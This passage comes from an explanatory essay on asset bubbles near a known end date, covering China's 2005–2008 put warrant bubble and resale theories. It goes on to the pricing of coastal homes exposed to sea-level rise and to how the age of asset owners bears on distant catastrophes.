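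The strike price was by then 7.89 yuan, so the warrant could pay at most 0.29 yuan, but it closed that day at 0.54 yuan. From the next trading day it could no longer pay anything, yet it still sold at a positive price. Thirteen of the 16 warrants sold for more than they could possibly pay, for six days on average.

The strike price is an even looser ceiling on a put warrant's value, since the warrant cannot pay more than that and would pay that much only if the shares became worthless. WuLiangYe's warrant closed above its strike price on two days in June 2007, and another company's did so on three. Powers and Xiao (2014) used three standard pricing models and also found the put warrants far too expensive, by about 1.2 yuan on average.

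### What backward induction predicts and what traders did

WuLiangYe's warrant last traded on 26 March 2008. Someone who bought it that day could neither resell it nor gain by exercising it. By the same backward induction that made the village notes worthless, its price should have been zero from 10 March, when the ceiling reached zero. The share prices were as public as the mayor's announcement, since the shares traded on the same exchanges as the warrants. But two weeks before the last day, the warrant still cost 0.44 yuan.

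The average price of the 16 warrants fell slowly at first and then quickly. The last two rows of the table cover only the 13 warrants that had no chance of paying anything by their last day.

| Time left | Average price | Average daily turnover |
|---|---|---|
| 50 trading days | 1.4 yuan | about 100% |
| 6 trading days | 0.7 yuan | about 400% |
| Last day, opening | 0.18 yuan | 1,235% over the whole day |
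| Last day, close | 0.02 yuan | |

Daily turnover of 100% means that people traded as many warrants in a day as existed. American shares listed in New York had a turnover of about 100% a year. On the last day, the warrants changed hands about once every 20 minutes. One of them, issued by WanHua, opened that day at 0.34 yuan. During the final half hour it doubled from 0.07 to nearly 0.15 yuan, fell back, rose again and closed at 0.09 yuan, a few minutes before it became worthless.

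Chinese law banned short selling of shares and warrants, so traders who knew that a warrant was worthless could not bet against it. They could only avoid it or buy it to resell. The Shanghai exchange let selected brokers create and sell extra warrants, which has much the same effect as short selling. But the brokers needed approval each time, and they could not create many more warrants than there were shares to deliver. They added up to 4.3 billion warrants to the original 2.2 billion from the bank ZhaoHang. The ZhaoHang warrant still sold for 0.63 yuan on average while its value was close to zero, and on one day people traded 45.7 billion yuan (roughly $6.5 billion) of it.

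### Who was buying

Some investors did not understand the warrants. When trading in the 13 worthless warrants ended, unfilled buy orders averaged 1.1 million yuan per warrant. Holders of nine of the warrants exercised them, selling shares to the company for less than the market price, and lost an average of 326,000 yuan per warrant.

Other traders knew what they were doing. Xiong and Yu cite a Shanghai exchange report which found that the most active 1% of accounts made up half of the trading in warrants and profited from it. These traders needed people to sell to, and new investors kept arriving, with the number of individual brokerage accounts in China growing from 80 million to 140 million between 2005 and 2007.

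Xiong and Yu considered whether investors might have bought the warrants as insurance against a collapse in the share price. A price of 0.44 yuan would make sense as insurance only if WuLiangYe's shares had a 5.6% chance of becoming worthless within 15 trading days. Shareholders would then have needed a return of about 99% a year to accept the risk, when bank deposits paid less than 5%. The warrants' prices also had almost no correlation with share prices. The warrants didn't resemble lottery tickets either, which offer a small chance of a large gain, because their large price changes were more often falls than rises.

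Pearson, Yang and Zhang (2019), in another paper called *The Chinese Warrants Bubble*, examined the records of 81,811 investors who traded put warrants through a Chinese securities firm. Hardly anyone who held a warrant also held the underlying share, which is further evidence that buyers did not want insurance. Half of all holdings lasted an hour or less and three quarters lasted no more than a day, so a last day six weeks away was far beyond most buyers' investment horizon.

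Such short holding periods can keep the price up. Suppose a trader knows a warrant is worthless but thinks there is a 2% chance that the next buyer will not understand this and will pay 1 yuan. Otherwise the next buyer will also know it is worthless and make the same calculation. Ignoring brokers' fees, a warrant with n sales still to come is worth 1 − 0.98ⁿ yuan to her.

| Sales still to come | Highest price an informed trader will pay |
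|---|---|
| 157 | 0.96 yuan |
| 30 | 0.45 yuan |
| 12 | 0.22 yuan |
| 1 | 0.02 yuan |

The first row represents a typical warrant with 54 trading days left, using the average turnover of 291% a day in the period of zero value. The row with 12 sales represents a typical last day. If people had held each warrant for a week, it would have been sold only about 11 times in the whole period, and informed traders would have paid about 0.20 yuan at the start. In Dow and Gorton's model, many resales keep good news about a share out of its price, and here they keep out the news that a warrant is worthless, as long as some buyers do not understand it.

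### Paying for the chance to sell to an optimist

*Speculative Investor Behavior in a Stock Market with Heterogeneous Expectations* (Harrison and Kreps, 1978) gave the classic explanation of why people pay extra for the right to resell. In its example, a share pays either £1 or nothing in each period, and £1 in the next period is worth 75p now. Two groups of investors see the same information but draw different conclusions from it, and each is certain it is right. Nobody can sell short, and each group has enough money to buy all the shares.

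| | After a period with no dividend | After a period with a dividend |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a dividend next, according to group A | 50% | 33% |
| Chance of a dividend next, according to group B | 33% | 75% |
| Most that group A would pay to keep the share for ever | £1.33 | £1.22 |
| Most that group B would pay to keep the share for ever | £1.45 | £1.91 |
| Lowest price at which the market settles | £1.85 | £2.08 |

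After a period with no dividend, group A buys the shares. It expects a dividend soon, and it knows that group B will take the dividend as a sign of more to come and overpay. When the dividend arrives, A sells to B. B will pay £2.08 because it expects more dividends and can sell the shares back to A when the dividends stop. The price is therefore always higher than anyone thinks the dividends are worth.

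This extra amount shrinks as a known last date approaches. Suppose the share in the example will pay its last dividend on a known date, and its latest dividend was zero. With no last date, the price is 39p more than either group would pay to keep the share. The extra amount is 21p with three possible dividends left, 12p with two, and zero with one, because the last buyer has nobody to sell to.

As the theory predicts, the warrants' prices also declined without a sudden crash as the last day approached. If resale value accounts for the price, warrants should cost more when people trade them more often and when their prices vary more, since both suggest more disagreement. They should cost less when there are more of them, because optimists with limited money then have more to buy. Xiong and Yu found all three patterns when they compared warrants with the same number of days left.

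Harrison and Kreps's theory fits the warrants less well in their last weeks. It assumes that investors disagree about dividends nobody can yet observe, but after 7 March everyone should have agreed that WuLiangYe's warrant would pay nothing. When everyone agrees on that, the theory predicts a price of zero. It can explain the positive price in those weeks only if some buyers misunderstood the warrant and others knew that such buyers existed.

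### Coming back after a win

Pearson and colleagues have a different explanation. At midnight on 30 May 2007, the Chinese government announced that it was tripling the tax on share trades, and shares fell by about 6% that day. Warrants were exempt from the tax, and put warrants were the only security people could buy to gain from a falling market. The five put warrants then trading rose by 57.6% on average in a single day, and their turnover increased about twelvefold.

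The investors' records suggest that the rise continued because people were more likely to buy a warrant again if they had made money on earlier ones. The jump on 30 May gave many of them a profit, so they bought again, which pushed prices up further and gave others a profit. When Pearson and colleagues added an estimate of this buying to Xiong and Yu's comparison, high turnover and variable prices were no longer associated with higher warrant prices. They concluded that the evidence does not support the resale theory in this case, although they add in Pearson, Yang and Zhang (2022), *Feedback Trading and the Chinese Put Warrants Bubble*, that the theory may matter in others.

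Their account explains the summer of 2007 better than it explains the whole episode. Twelve of the 18 put warrants had expired by 30 May, and they too had sold for more than the Black-Scholes model implies, by 0.11 to 0.61 yuan on average. After 30 May the excess was 0.95 to 3.41 yuan, so the tax seems to have made an existing gap much larger. The two explanations also overlap, since a person who buys because she made money last time still expects to resell within hours.

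### Waiting for others to sell

The dot-com boom of the late 1990s, when internet and technology shares rose to extraordinary prices, was different because nobody knew when it would end. Abreu and Brunnermeier (2003), in *Bubbles and Crashes*, explain how informed traders can let such a bubble continue. The traders discover one after another that a price is too high, and it takes several of them selling at once to bring it down. Each knows that others have noticed too, but not how many or when they will sell.

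A trader in this position gains by holding the shares for a while. Suppose that the price is rising 2 percentage points a month faster than safe assets, and that a crash would wipe out a fifth of it. She does best to hold as long as the chance of a crash in the next month is below 10%, because a 10% chance of losing 20% costs her 2% on average. If the overpricing grows to two fifths of the price, the limit falls to 5%. She and the other traders therefore each sell some time after learning that the price is too high.

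Even if everyone knows that the bubble cannot last longer than, say, three years, traders who noticed it at different times have different ideas of when it began. There is therefore no date by which they all know it will have ended, so backward induction has no final date to start from. Public news can then cause a much larger fall than its content would justify, because traders learn from it when the others will sell. Abreu and Brunnermeier (2002), in *Synchronization risk and delayed arbitrage*, find a similar delay when traders must pay to keep their positions open.

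Informed traders cannot sustain the bubble on their own. Levin (2006), in lecture notes also called *Bubbles and Crashes*, points out that a speculative bubble could not exist if all traders were rational and started from the same beliefs, even if they had different information. Someone else has to keep buying at the high price, as inexperienced investors did in China.

Hedge funds, which invest for wealthy clients and can usually sell short, are the traders most likely to correct a price that is too high. Brunnermeier and Nagel (2004) found that during the dot-com boom the funds invested heavily in technology shares instead of betting against them, and avoided much of the later fall by cutting their holdings of particular shares before they dropped. This fits traders who know that prices are too high and try to sell just in time. It could also fit funds that were good at picking shares,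 but in either case the funds did not bring prices down.

Abreu and Brunnermeier's model fits the warrants less well than it fits dot-com shares. Every trader could look up the last day and the share price, so it is hard to see how they could have learned one after another that the warrants were worthless. The bubble in the model also ends in a crash, whereas the warrants' prices declined over weeks. But the warrants' active traders did resemble the hedge funds. Xiong and Yu tested strategies of buying whichever warrants had just risen and found that they made no profit, which suggests that other people were already using them.

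### Investors who know only what they have lived through

The traders in these explanations are all in the market together. In Klishchuk (2022), *Buy-and-resell Overpricing and Investor Experience*, one generation replaces another, and most investors die before the asset makes its only payment, £1 on an unknown date. Every investor is born with the same beliefs about how long the payment will take and revises them only from what happens during her own life. Investors cannot sell short.

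Suppose each new investor thinks there is a 50% chance that the asset will never pay. If it is going to pay, she thinks there is a 10% chance each year that it will do so, so she starts with a 5% chance of being paid in her first year. By her 20th year, if it still has not paid, she thinks the chance is only 1.2%. She would therefore like to own the asset when she is new and later sell it to a newer investor, who thinks a payment is more likely.

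If the interest rate is 5%, investors live for 60 years and people can trade at any moment, the price is 50p. At that price, a newcomer gives up 2.5p a year in interest for a 5% chance of gaining 50p, which is also worth 2.5p. If buyers had to keep the asset for the rest of their lives, none would pay more than 34p. The other 16p comes from being able to resell to newer investors, who have not yet been disappointed.

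Klishchuk proved that the price exceeds what buyers who had to keep the asset would pay if and only if the oldest investors are not the ones who think the payment is most imminent. If everyone believed that the payment was becoming more likely every year, the old would value the asset most and have no reason to resell it. The gap can also be much larger than in this example. If investors are optimistic enough at birth, the price reaches the full £1, as if the payment were due immediately, however little a buyer would pay to keep the asset for life.

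If the unknown event were a disaster instead of a payment, people who reason the same way would grow more confident with each year without a disaster. Those who had gone longest without seeing one would value the asset most. The price would reflect their view, because the more worried newcomers could not sell short.

The warrants had a published expiry date, so Klishchuk's model does not describe them directly. But newcomers who ignore the past, like those in the model, may explain why earlier losses did not stop the overpricing. By 2007 several put warrants had expired worthless, yet the last eight of the 16 sold for an average of 1.47 yuan when their value was close to zero, compared with 0.53 yuan for the first eight. Many of the later buyers had probably opened their accounts too recently to have seen a warrant expire.

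### Laboratory markets

Economists can remove most of the doubts about an asset's value by creating the asset themselves in a laboratory. Since an experiment by Smith, Suchanek and Williams in 1988, they have often given volunteers cash and shares, told them what dividends the shares may pay and when they will pay the last one, and let them trade for real money. If a share pays 24p on average in each of 15 periods, it is worth £3.60 at the start, £1.20 with five periods left and nothing after the last dividend.

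In the middle of the game, first-time players usually pay far more than the remaining dividends are worth, and the price then crashes shortly before the end. When the same people play again, the price moves towards the value of the remaining dividends, usually by the third round. Smith and his colleagues thought that new players overpay because they doubt that the others are rational and hope to sell to them. Xiong and Yu note that allowing short selling tends to lower prices in these experiments. The lack of short selling in China raised them.

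The hope of reselling cannot explain all of the overpricing. Lei, Noussair and Plott (2001) ran markets in which buyers could not resell their shares, and some still paid more than the dividends could be worth. Part of the overpricing must therefore be simple error, like that of the investors who exercised worthless warrants.

Hirota and Sunder (2007) varied the traders' horizon, which makes theirs the laboratory test closest to the case of owners who die before an event. In some sessions, volunteers kept trading until the share paid its dividend. In others, trading stopped earlier, and the owners received an amount that depended on the predicted price in the next period, as if they had sold to a younger generation. The price settled near the share's value when traders could wait for the dividend, but drifted away from it and sometimes formed bubbles when they had to leave early. The traders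 who left early understood the dividend, but they had to guess what someone else would pay, and they tended to project recent prices forward instead of working backward from the dividend.

Moinas and Pouget (2013) reduced the hot potato to a simple bubble game, in which three people in turn can buy an asset that they all know is worthless. Each price is ten times the one before. Buyers put in €1 of their own and get back €10 if the next person buys, and nothing otherwise. They do not know their place in line, but they can partly infer it from the price. The first price is 1 with probability 1/2, 10 with probability 1/4, 100 with probability 1/8, and so on. Someone who sees a price of 100 or more therefore has a 4/7 chance of being last. If she is sure that any person after her would buy, her €1 brings back €4.29 on average, so buying can make sense.

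This works only if the first price has no upper limit. With a limit, whoever sees the highest possible price knows that she is last and should refuse. The person who sees the price one step below should then refuse too, and so on down to the lowest price. Many people still bought in this version, and they bought more often when their price was more steps below the highest. They seem to have been able to reason back only one or two steps from the end, or to have doubted that others could reason further. A known last date is easier to act on when it is two sales away than when it is twenty sales away.

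When the last date is unknown, prices can instead be too low. In *Pricing Indefinitely Lived Assets*, Duffy, Jiang and Xie (2023) let people trade a share that paid a fixed dividend each period and then had a fixed chance of surviving to the next. If it didn't survive, it became worthless. With a dividend of £1 and a 90% chance of survival, such a share would pay an expected total of £10. People paid only about 40% of the expected total, and prices stayed low even in the third round.

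To find the reason, Duffy and colleagues changed one thing at a time. In one version, people traded for a fixed number of periods and learned only afterwards how many dividends the share would pay. In another, the number of trading periods was also uncertain, but the dividends still came at the end. In both versions the price was close to the average total dividend, so the uncertain length of trading had not caused the low prices. Prices were low only when the share might cease to exist between one trade and the next.

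The likely explanation is that people apply a discount for risk over and over again. In the example, the share is worth £1 now plus a 90% chance of having the same share in the next period. Suppose someone treats that 90% chance as if it were worth 75% of the share. The share is then worth £V, where

V = 1 + 0.75 × V

so V is £4 instead of £10. Duffy and colleagues measured their volunteers' dislike of risk and found that it could explain prices of about 70% of the average total. A second calculation, which left out the dislike of risk and assumed instead that people give too much weight to the small chance that the share will die, came closer to the prices they actually paid. Eleven other studies of assets with an uncertain end had mixed results, with prices too high in some and too low in others, though most of them differed in several other ways too.

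### When a known last date reaches the price early

Knowing the date does not explain why people respond early or late. All the warrants had a published last day, and so did the laboratory shares that people overpaid for.

Dividends along the way help keep an asset's price close to its value, provided that owners can collect them. An orchard's buyers receive a harvest every year, so a buyer who misjudges what the next buyer will pay still has the harvests. The warrants paid nothing before they expired. In Hirota and Sunder's sessions, the price diverged from the value of a dividend that was certain to be paid once owners had to sell before receiving it.

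Short selling also helps, but it is risky even when the last day is certain. Someone who could have sold a typical warrant short at 1 yuan on 29 May 2007 would have faced a loss of nearly 60% by the next evening. She would have profited in the end only if she had enough money to keep the position open until the warrant expired. As the last day approaches, there is less time for such losses to force short sellers out, which is one reason to expect prices to correct late.

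Experience seems to matter most. In the laboratory, the price usually starts to follow the remaining dividends after the same people have watched the same asset expire two or three times. In China, newcomers replaced the people who had learned, and the overpricing grew. Nobody can practice for an event that will happen once, decades from now, and the people who will own shares just before it may not yet have started to invest. If buyers allow for such an event early, they will have to do so by reasoning, and trust that later buyers can do the same.

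## Coastal homes likely to flood after their present owners have sold

About 2% of American homes, worth $882 billion, could be under water by 2100, according to an estimate from the property website Zillow cited in *Does Climate Change Affect Real Estate Prices?* (Baldauf, Garlappi and Yannelis, 2020). A 45-year-old who buys one of these homes in 2026 would be 119 in 2100. If the house is sold every ten years, it will have had seven more owners by then. Most buyers will take out a mortgage, usually for 30 years, and a loan of that length made before about 2070 will end before 2100.

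These homes closely resemble the cottage with the flood in 2045. The damage is decades away, most of today's owners will have moved or died by then, and each sale passes the risk to a new owner. The main difference is that nobody knows when these homes will flood, and buyers disagree about whether they will flood at all.

Homes also allow a comparison that is impossible for a whole market, because two houses on the same street may be alike except that one stands slightly lower. If buyers care only about the years they will live there, the two should sell for the same price. If they also care about resale value, the lower house should sell for less, but a one-year tenant should pay the same rent for either.

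### Neighbouring homes at different heights

Bernstein, Gustafson and Lewis (2018), in *Disaster on the Horizon*, studied 465,730 sales of American homes within a quarter of a mile of the coast between 2007 and 2016. They called a home exposed if a six-foot rise in average sea level would flood it at the highest tides. About 30% of the homes were exposed, and these sold for 3% more per square foot than the rest, because they tend to be nearer the beach.

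The researchers compared homes that sold in the same month and zip code, had the same number of bedrooms, were almost the same distance from the water and differed in elevation by no more than about two metres. In one such group in Chesapeake, Virginia, the homes exposed to sea level rise were only half a metre to a metre lower than the safe ones. Across all the groups, exposed homes sold for 6.6% less. The discount was larger for homes that the sea would reach sooner.

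| Rise in sea level that would flood the home | Discount |
|---|---|
| 1 foot | 14.7% |
| 2–3 feet | 13.8% |
| 4–5 feet | 7.8% |
| 6 feet | 4.4% |

Even under pessimistic forecasts, the homes that would flood with six feet of sea level rise will stay dry for almost a century. Bernstein and colleagues also found no difference in rent between exposed and unexposed homes in listings they collected in November 2017. Buyers therefore seem to have paid less for exposed homes because of flooding they would not live to see, not because the homes were worse to live in.

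The discount for exposure to rising seas was about 10% on second homes and investment properties. Homes that buyers meant to live in sold at no discount on average, but at a discount of 8.5% in areas where people worried most about climate change. Bernstein and colleagues think that investors and second-home buyers are better informed, since they tend to have higher incomes and credit scores. These buyers are also more than five times as likely as other owners to sell to another investor or second-home buyer. This matters because an owner who knows about the flood risk loses money on resale only if her buyer knows too.

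The discount on second homes and investment properties almost disappeared where many buyers competed. A buyer who bids less because of future flooding is unlikely to make the highest of ten offers, but the typical home sale in the data attracted only one offer.

### A $500,000 home that the sea will take in 50 years

Suppose a home would be worth $500,000 if the sea never reached it, and everyone expects the sea to destroy both house and land in 50 years. As with the orchard, the price should fall by today's value of everything after that date:

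500,000 / (1 + r)⁵⁰

| Discount rate | Fall in price if the loss is 50 years away | Fall in price if the loss is 100 years away |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | $114,100 (22.8%) | $26,000 (5.2%) |
| 6% | $27,100 (5.4%) | $1,500 (0.3%) |

On the same home, the average discount that Bernstein and colleagues measured would be $33,000, and the discount for six-foot homes would be $22,000. If the loss is 50 years away, $33,000 is slightly more than buyers should deduct at 6% and less than a third of the right amount at 3%. If it is 100 years away, $22,000 is most of the right amount at 3% and about 15 times the right amount at 6%. The same measured discount can therefore mean that buyers allow too little for flooding, allow for it correctly or exaggerate it, depending on the discount rate.

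Bernstein and colleagues used a discount rate of 2.6%, which Giglio and colleagues had estimated from long leases. A 100-year lease ends on a known date, long after its buyer has died, yet in Britain and Singapore such leases sell for less than homes owned outright. At 2.6%, a loss 100 years away should lower the price by 7.7%. With this rate, Bernstein and colleagues calculated that buyers expected the sea to take the one-foot homes in 78 years and the six-foot homes in 122. Other reasonable rates gave answers as low as 41 and 64 years.

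### Why similar data gave different answers

Murfin and Spiegel (2020), in *Is the Risk of Sea Level Rise Capitalized in Residential Real Estate?*, also used a large database of coastal home sales, but found that the risk of sea level rise had little or no effect on prices. Their estimates were precise, so a small sample does not explain the result.

Murfin and Spiegel used the fact that land rises in some places and sinks in others. The sea arrives sooner where land sinks, so two homes at the same height and distance from the water can be expected to flood at different times. This avoids a weakness in comparing neighbours at different heights, since the higher house may also have a better view or suffer less from today's storms. Part of the 6.6% discount that Bernstein and colleagues found could reflect such advantages. But they still found a discount after leaving out homes with waterfront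 views and areas with recent floods, and better views should also have raised rents.

Comparing places where land is rising with places where it is sinking also has a weakness. Baldauf and colleagues point out that places where the land is sinking, such as Texas and Louisiana, tend to have more people who doubt climate change. If doubters pay full price for exposed homes, this comparison will show that exposure has little effect on prices.

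*A Market-Based Measure of Ambiguity Aversion* (Barnett, Dice and colleagues, 2025) supports this explanation. The paper estimates the year in which the sea would cover each home in 17 coastal metropolitan areas and compares those years with sale prices from 2001 to 2016. Across all counties, the estimated year had no reliable effect on price. In counties with above-average concern about climate change, a home due to flood ten years earlier sold for about 1% less, and one due to flood 100 years earlier sold for 8.8% to 10.5% less.

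From these figures they inferred a discount rate of 2.34%. At that rate, a home due to flood in 100 years should cost about 9% less than one due to flood in 200 years, but a home due to flood in 200 years should cost under 1% less than one due to flood in 300. The estimate fits the nearer dates much better than the distant ones, and the average home in the study will stay dry for more than 200 years. The researchers describe the draft as very preliminary.

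Barnett and colleagues also found that worried buyers paid less when forecasts for a home disagreed more. These buyers acted as if the worst of three climate scenarios had a probability of about one half, instead of one third. Uncertainty about when a home will flood can therefore lower its price, as can the expectation that it will flood soon.

### Doubters buy the exposed homes

Baldauf and colleagues measured the effect of belief in climate change by matching sales of more than ten million homes with flood projections and a Yale survey of opinion in each county. Where the share of believers was one standard deviation (a typical variation between counties) above the national average, homes projected to be under water sold for about 7% less. They could not tell whether believers were overreacting, doubters were underreacting, or both.

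Baldauf and colleagues suggest that the discount on exposed homes survives because people like to live among neighbours who think as they do. Without that preference, doubters might outbid believers for every exposed home, as the optimists did in Harrison and Kreps's share market, until the discount disappeared. Suppose a doubter values an exposed house at $500,000, a believer values the same house at $465,000, and each will pay another $40,000 to live among like-minded people. Houses then cost $505,000 in the believers' neighbourhood and $540,000 in the doubters'. A doubter won't buy the cheaper house, because without like-minded neighbours it is worth only $500,000 to her. If both groups would pay less than $35,000 extra for like-minded neighbours, doubters would buy in the believers' neighbourhood and bid up the price.

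Some sorting of coastal homeowners by belief has already happened. *Sea level rise impacts on residential real estate value in Hawaiʻi* (Khan, Tarui and colleagues, 2025) describes evidence that Republicans are more likely than Democrats to own exposed homes. The gap was about 10 percentage points for highly exposed homes, and across exposed homes it more than doubled between 2012 and 2018. The paper also describes a door-to-door survey in Rhode Island, where 40% of people living in coastal flood zones were "not at all" worried about flooding over the next ten years. The economists who ran it estimated that coastal homes there were overpriced by 13%.

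When property websites began to show a flood score for each home, homes labelled as having extreme risk sold for 3.3% less, according to *The price and distributional impact of flood risk disclosure*. Their buyers were increasingly people with lower incomes, older people, and people with mortgages insured by the Federal Housing Administration.

An older buyer may reasonably worry less about a flood in 50 years, but the flood lowers both the price she pays now and the price she gets when she sells. At a discount rate of 3%, a home that would be worth $500,000 without the flood, and nothing after it, should cost $386,000 today and $322,000 in 15 years. She gains much by selling before the flood only if the next buyer overpays.

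### Sales fell before prices did

When buyers become worried, sales may fall before prices do. Keys and Mulder (2022) found in *Neglected No More* that sales in the most exposed parts of coastal Florida fell by 20% between 2013 and 2016, relative to less exposed areas, while prices in both rose together. Prices then diverged, and by 2019 exposed homes were about 5% cheaper than the others.

Prices were slow to reflect the flood risk because sellers kept asking as much as their less exposed neighbours. Their homes took longer to sell, and unsold homes piled up. Keys (2025), in *Housing, Climate Risk, and Insurance*, reports that by 2019 buyers wanted a discount of 6.7%, more than the price figures showed. Those figures came only from completed sales, so an economist who looked only at prices in 2016 would have concluded that buyers were ignoring the flood risk.

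The discount grew in most of the studies that followed it over time. Bernstein and colleagues found that it rose from 8.7% to 14.8% on second homes and investment properties after 2014, when new scientific reports had raised forecasts of sea-level rise. It did not rise on homes that buyers meant to live in. In Hawaiʻi, Khan and colleagues followed homes that sold at least twice between 2000 and 2022. Those that a three-foot rise in sea level would flood gained 0.8% a year less in value than others, which adds up to about 16% over 22 years. *Sea Level Rise and Home Prices* (Tyndall, 2021) found the same annual gap for exposed homes on Long Island from 2000 to 2017.

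Some of this growth would happen even if nobody became more worried, because the flood gets closer. If an exposed home already sells at a 10% discount, the passing of time alone should slow its yearly price growth by about 0.3 percentage points at a discount rate of 3%, and by 0.7 points at 6%. So buyers' growing worry must explain most of the gap in Hawaiʻi if the rate is 3%, but need explain very little of it if the rate is 6%.

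Buyers who lived in Hawaiʻi discounted homes at risk of flooding more than buyers from elsewhere did. Homes that a two-foot rise in sea level would flood gained 1.4% a year less when local people bought them, and 0.7% less when outsiders did. This may be because local buyers know more about the shoreline, but people in Hawaiʻi are also more concerned about climate change than the average American.

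Investors in bonds issued by American towns and counties reacted at about the same time as Florida's home buyers. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Gustafson and colleagues (2022) found in *Sea Level Rise Exposure and Municipal Bond Yields* that the prices of these bonds began to reflect the danger in 2013, when worst-case forecasts of sea level rise increased. The effect was larger for bonds with more years left to run, as we would expect if investors were looking ahead.

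How the discount has changed since 2022 is less clear. Phan and Weitzel (2025) report in *Sea Level Rise and Effects on House Prices* that homes expected to flood sooner still sell for less, but they do not compare recent years with earlier ones. In 2025 WLRN's *Floods of trouble* described a neighbourhood of Fort Lauderdale where home values had largely recovered after a severe flood in April 2023.

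Recent falls in the price of Florida flats are also a poor measure of how much buyers fear flooding. Cheng (2026), in *Capitalizing Risk, Regulation, and Revised Perceptions*, found that after a block of flats in Surfside collapsed in 2021, killing 98 people, flats in buildings of three or more storeys lost 3.4% of their value relative to those in lower buildings. The gap widened to 6.1% after a 2022 law required inspections and repair funds. Flats in the newest buildings lost the most, perhaps because buyers had already allowed for repairs in the older ones. Similarly, a new report on flooding may not further lower the price of a coastal home whose danger has long been known.

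### Insurance bills

Insurance can make even owners with short horizons pay each year for a distant danger. The average American home insurance premium rose by 33% between 2020 and 2023, with the largest increases in the riskiest areas. This was partly because the price of reinsurance, which insurers buy to protect themselves against very large losses, doubled between 2018 and 2023. Keys reports that this lowered home values by an average of $8,400 in 2023. Values would hardly have changed if buyers had expected premiums to fall again soon. An extra $300 a year forever, roughly the increase due to reinsurance in the most exposed areas, has a present value of $10,000 at a 3% discount rate and $5,000 at 6%.

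The effect seems to have grown. Real Estate News (2025) reported that an updated version of the study, covering 74 million premiums from 2014 to 2024, found an 11% relative fall in home prices in riskier areas. *When Disaster Risk Becomes a Cost of Living* (deRitis and Saleh, 2026) reports that by July 2026 premiums had risen more than 60% since 2021 and more households had too little insurance.

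The property data company Cotality has a larger estimate. Its chief data officer told a conference in June 2026 that each 10% rise in premiums lowers a home's value by 4.6%, as PropertyCasualty360 (2026) reported. For a $500,000 home with a $4,000 premium, an extra $400 a year would lower the home's value by $23,000. A permanent $400 annual cost is worth that much only at a discount rate of 1.7%, so either buyers expect premiums to keep rising or the estimate includes other reasons why homes in risky areas lose value.

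These findings have little bearing on a flood in 2076. Home insurers set premiums a year at a time, so they charge for this year's storms. Ordinary American policies do not cover flooding, and only about 4% of American properties have separate flood insurance, according to the University of Oregon's *CAS economist shows the impact of climate change on US housing*.

### Leaving the loss with the lender

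A buyer who expects the sea to destroy a home soon can protect herself by borrowing. Suppose she buys the $500,000 home with a $400,000 loan at 6%, and the sea destroys the home after ten years. She would still owe $175,000 on a 15-year mortgage or $335,000 on a 30-year one. If the lender cannot pursue her for the rest of the debt, she can stop paying, and the lender loses whatever she owes. The longer loan therefore protects her better, and a lender who thinks the sea will come much later will be willing to grant it.

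Bakkensen, Phan and Wong (2024), in *Leveraging the Disagreement on Climate Change*, studied home sales along the East Coast from 2001 to 2016. Homes exposed to flooding sold for 6% less on average, and for about 10% less when the buyer came from a county worried about climate change. These buyers were also 3.4% more likely to use a mortgage for an exposed home than for a similar safe one, and more likely to choose a 30-year loan. Buyers from less worried counties showed no such pattern. Where buyers had lived before is a rough measure of their beliefs, but the results were similar when the researchers estimated beliefs from the prices people paid.

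Lenders can accept the flood risk because they often pass it on too. They sell many mortgages to the government-sponsored companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, whose fees do not depend on sea-level rise. The borrowing pattern was strongest among loans small enough for these companies to buy. Bakkensen and colleagues examined 90 million loans at government-sponsored companies and found that about a quarter, worth $2.2 trillion, were in areas with some risk of flooding.

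A buyer who can leave part of the loss with her lender should be willing to pay more for the home. The discounts in these studies may therefore be smaller than the losses buyers expect.

### If the catastrophe reached everyone

People also disagree about global catastrophes, and worried shareholders can sell to doubters just as worried homeowners can. Doubters might influence share prices even more than home prices, because they can buy shares without moving to a new neighbourhood and thousands of bidders compete for the same shares every day. Bernstein and colleagues found almost no discount in the busiest housing markets, where an optimist was most likely to make the winning bid. But pessimists can sell shares short, which gives them more influence over share prices than they have over home prices.

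Later buyers will also have more evidence about rising seas than they would about a sudden catastrophe. Tides rise and streets flood more often, so an owner in 2026 can expect the buyer in 2046 to know more about the danger than she does. If the danger were an event that comes without warning, the buyer in 2046 might know only that it had not happened yet.

Insurers and lenders would not help prices reflect the risk of a worldwide catastrophe either. Nobody would buy a policy that paid out after everyone had died, so house buyers would not learn of the risk from rising premiums. A mortgage protects someone who loses her home to the sea because she survives and can stop paying while keeping her other savings. If she dies in the catastrophe, she gains nothing from not having to repay the loan, although she will have had the use of the money until then.

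Finally, economists could not compare a threatened home with a safe one next door, because the catastrophe would threaten both equally. The same problem arises with a danger to every company.

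## Savers of different ages and catastrophes dated 2035 and 2045

The woman of 75 who lets out a cottage will be 94 in 2045, and an American woman of her age has about a one in five chance of living that long. A man of 40 will very probably be alive then and has plans for many years afterward. A catastrophe in 2045 would therefore fall within some owners' lifetimes but not others', so how much it matters to asset prices depends partly on how old the owners are.

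### Who will be alive

*United States Life Tables, 2024* (Arias, Xu and Tejada-Vera, 2026) applies the death rates of 2024 to 100,000 hypothetical newborns throughout their lives. Of these, 78,082 reach 70, 61,524 reach 79 and 29,462 reach 89. At those rates, someone who is 70 in 2026 has a 79% chance of being alive in 2035, at age 79 (61,524 / 78,082), and a 38% chance of being alive in 2045, at age 89 (29,462 / 78,082).

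| Age in 2026 | Chance of being alive in 2035 | Chance of being alive in 2045 |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 98% | 93% |
| 60 | 90% | 69% |
| 70 | 79% | 38% |
| 80 | 50% | 5% |

By the same method, Americans up to age 79 are more likely than not to live to 2035, and those up to 66 are more likely than not to live to 2045.

The true chances are probably a little higher, because death rates may keep falling. Life expectancy at birth rose by 0.6 years in 2024, to 79.0 years. Many households are also couples. If two 70-year-olds have independent chances of survival, there is a 61% chance that at least one of them will be alive in 2045.

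### Who owns the assets

Every quarter, the Federal Reserve estimates how much wealth households of each age hold. According to its *Distributional Financial Accounts Overview*, it divides national totals between groups using a household survey that takes place every three years, and forecasts the division for quarters after the latest survey. Wealth in America, a website that republishes the estimates, reports that households headed by someone under 40 had $11.4 trillion in the third quarter of 2025. Households whose head was aged 40 to 54 had $34.2 trillion, compared with $72.0 trillion for ages 55 to 69 and $55.3 trillion for ages 70 or over.

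Older households own even more of the shares. According to Voronoi, a website that publishes charts, households aged 70 or over held 38.9% of American households' shares and share funds in the second quarter of 2025, up from 18.9% in 1990. Voronoi also reports that this was almost twice what all households under 55 held, which implies about 20% for the under-55s and 41% for those aged 55 to 69. *Young People Like Stocks* (2026), a post on the investment blog A Wealth of Common Sense, puts the under-40s at 6%, which leaves about 14% for people aged 40 to 54.

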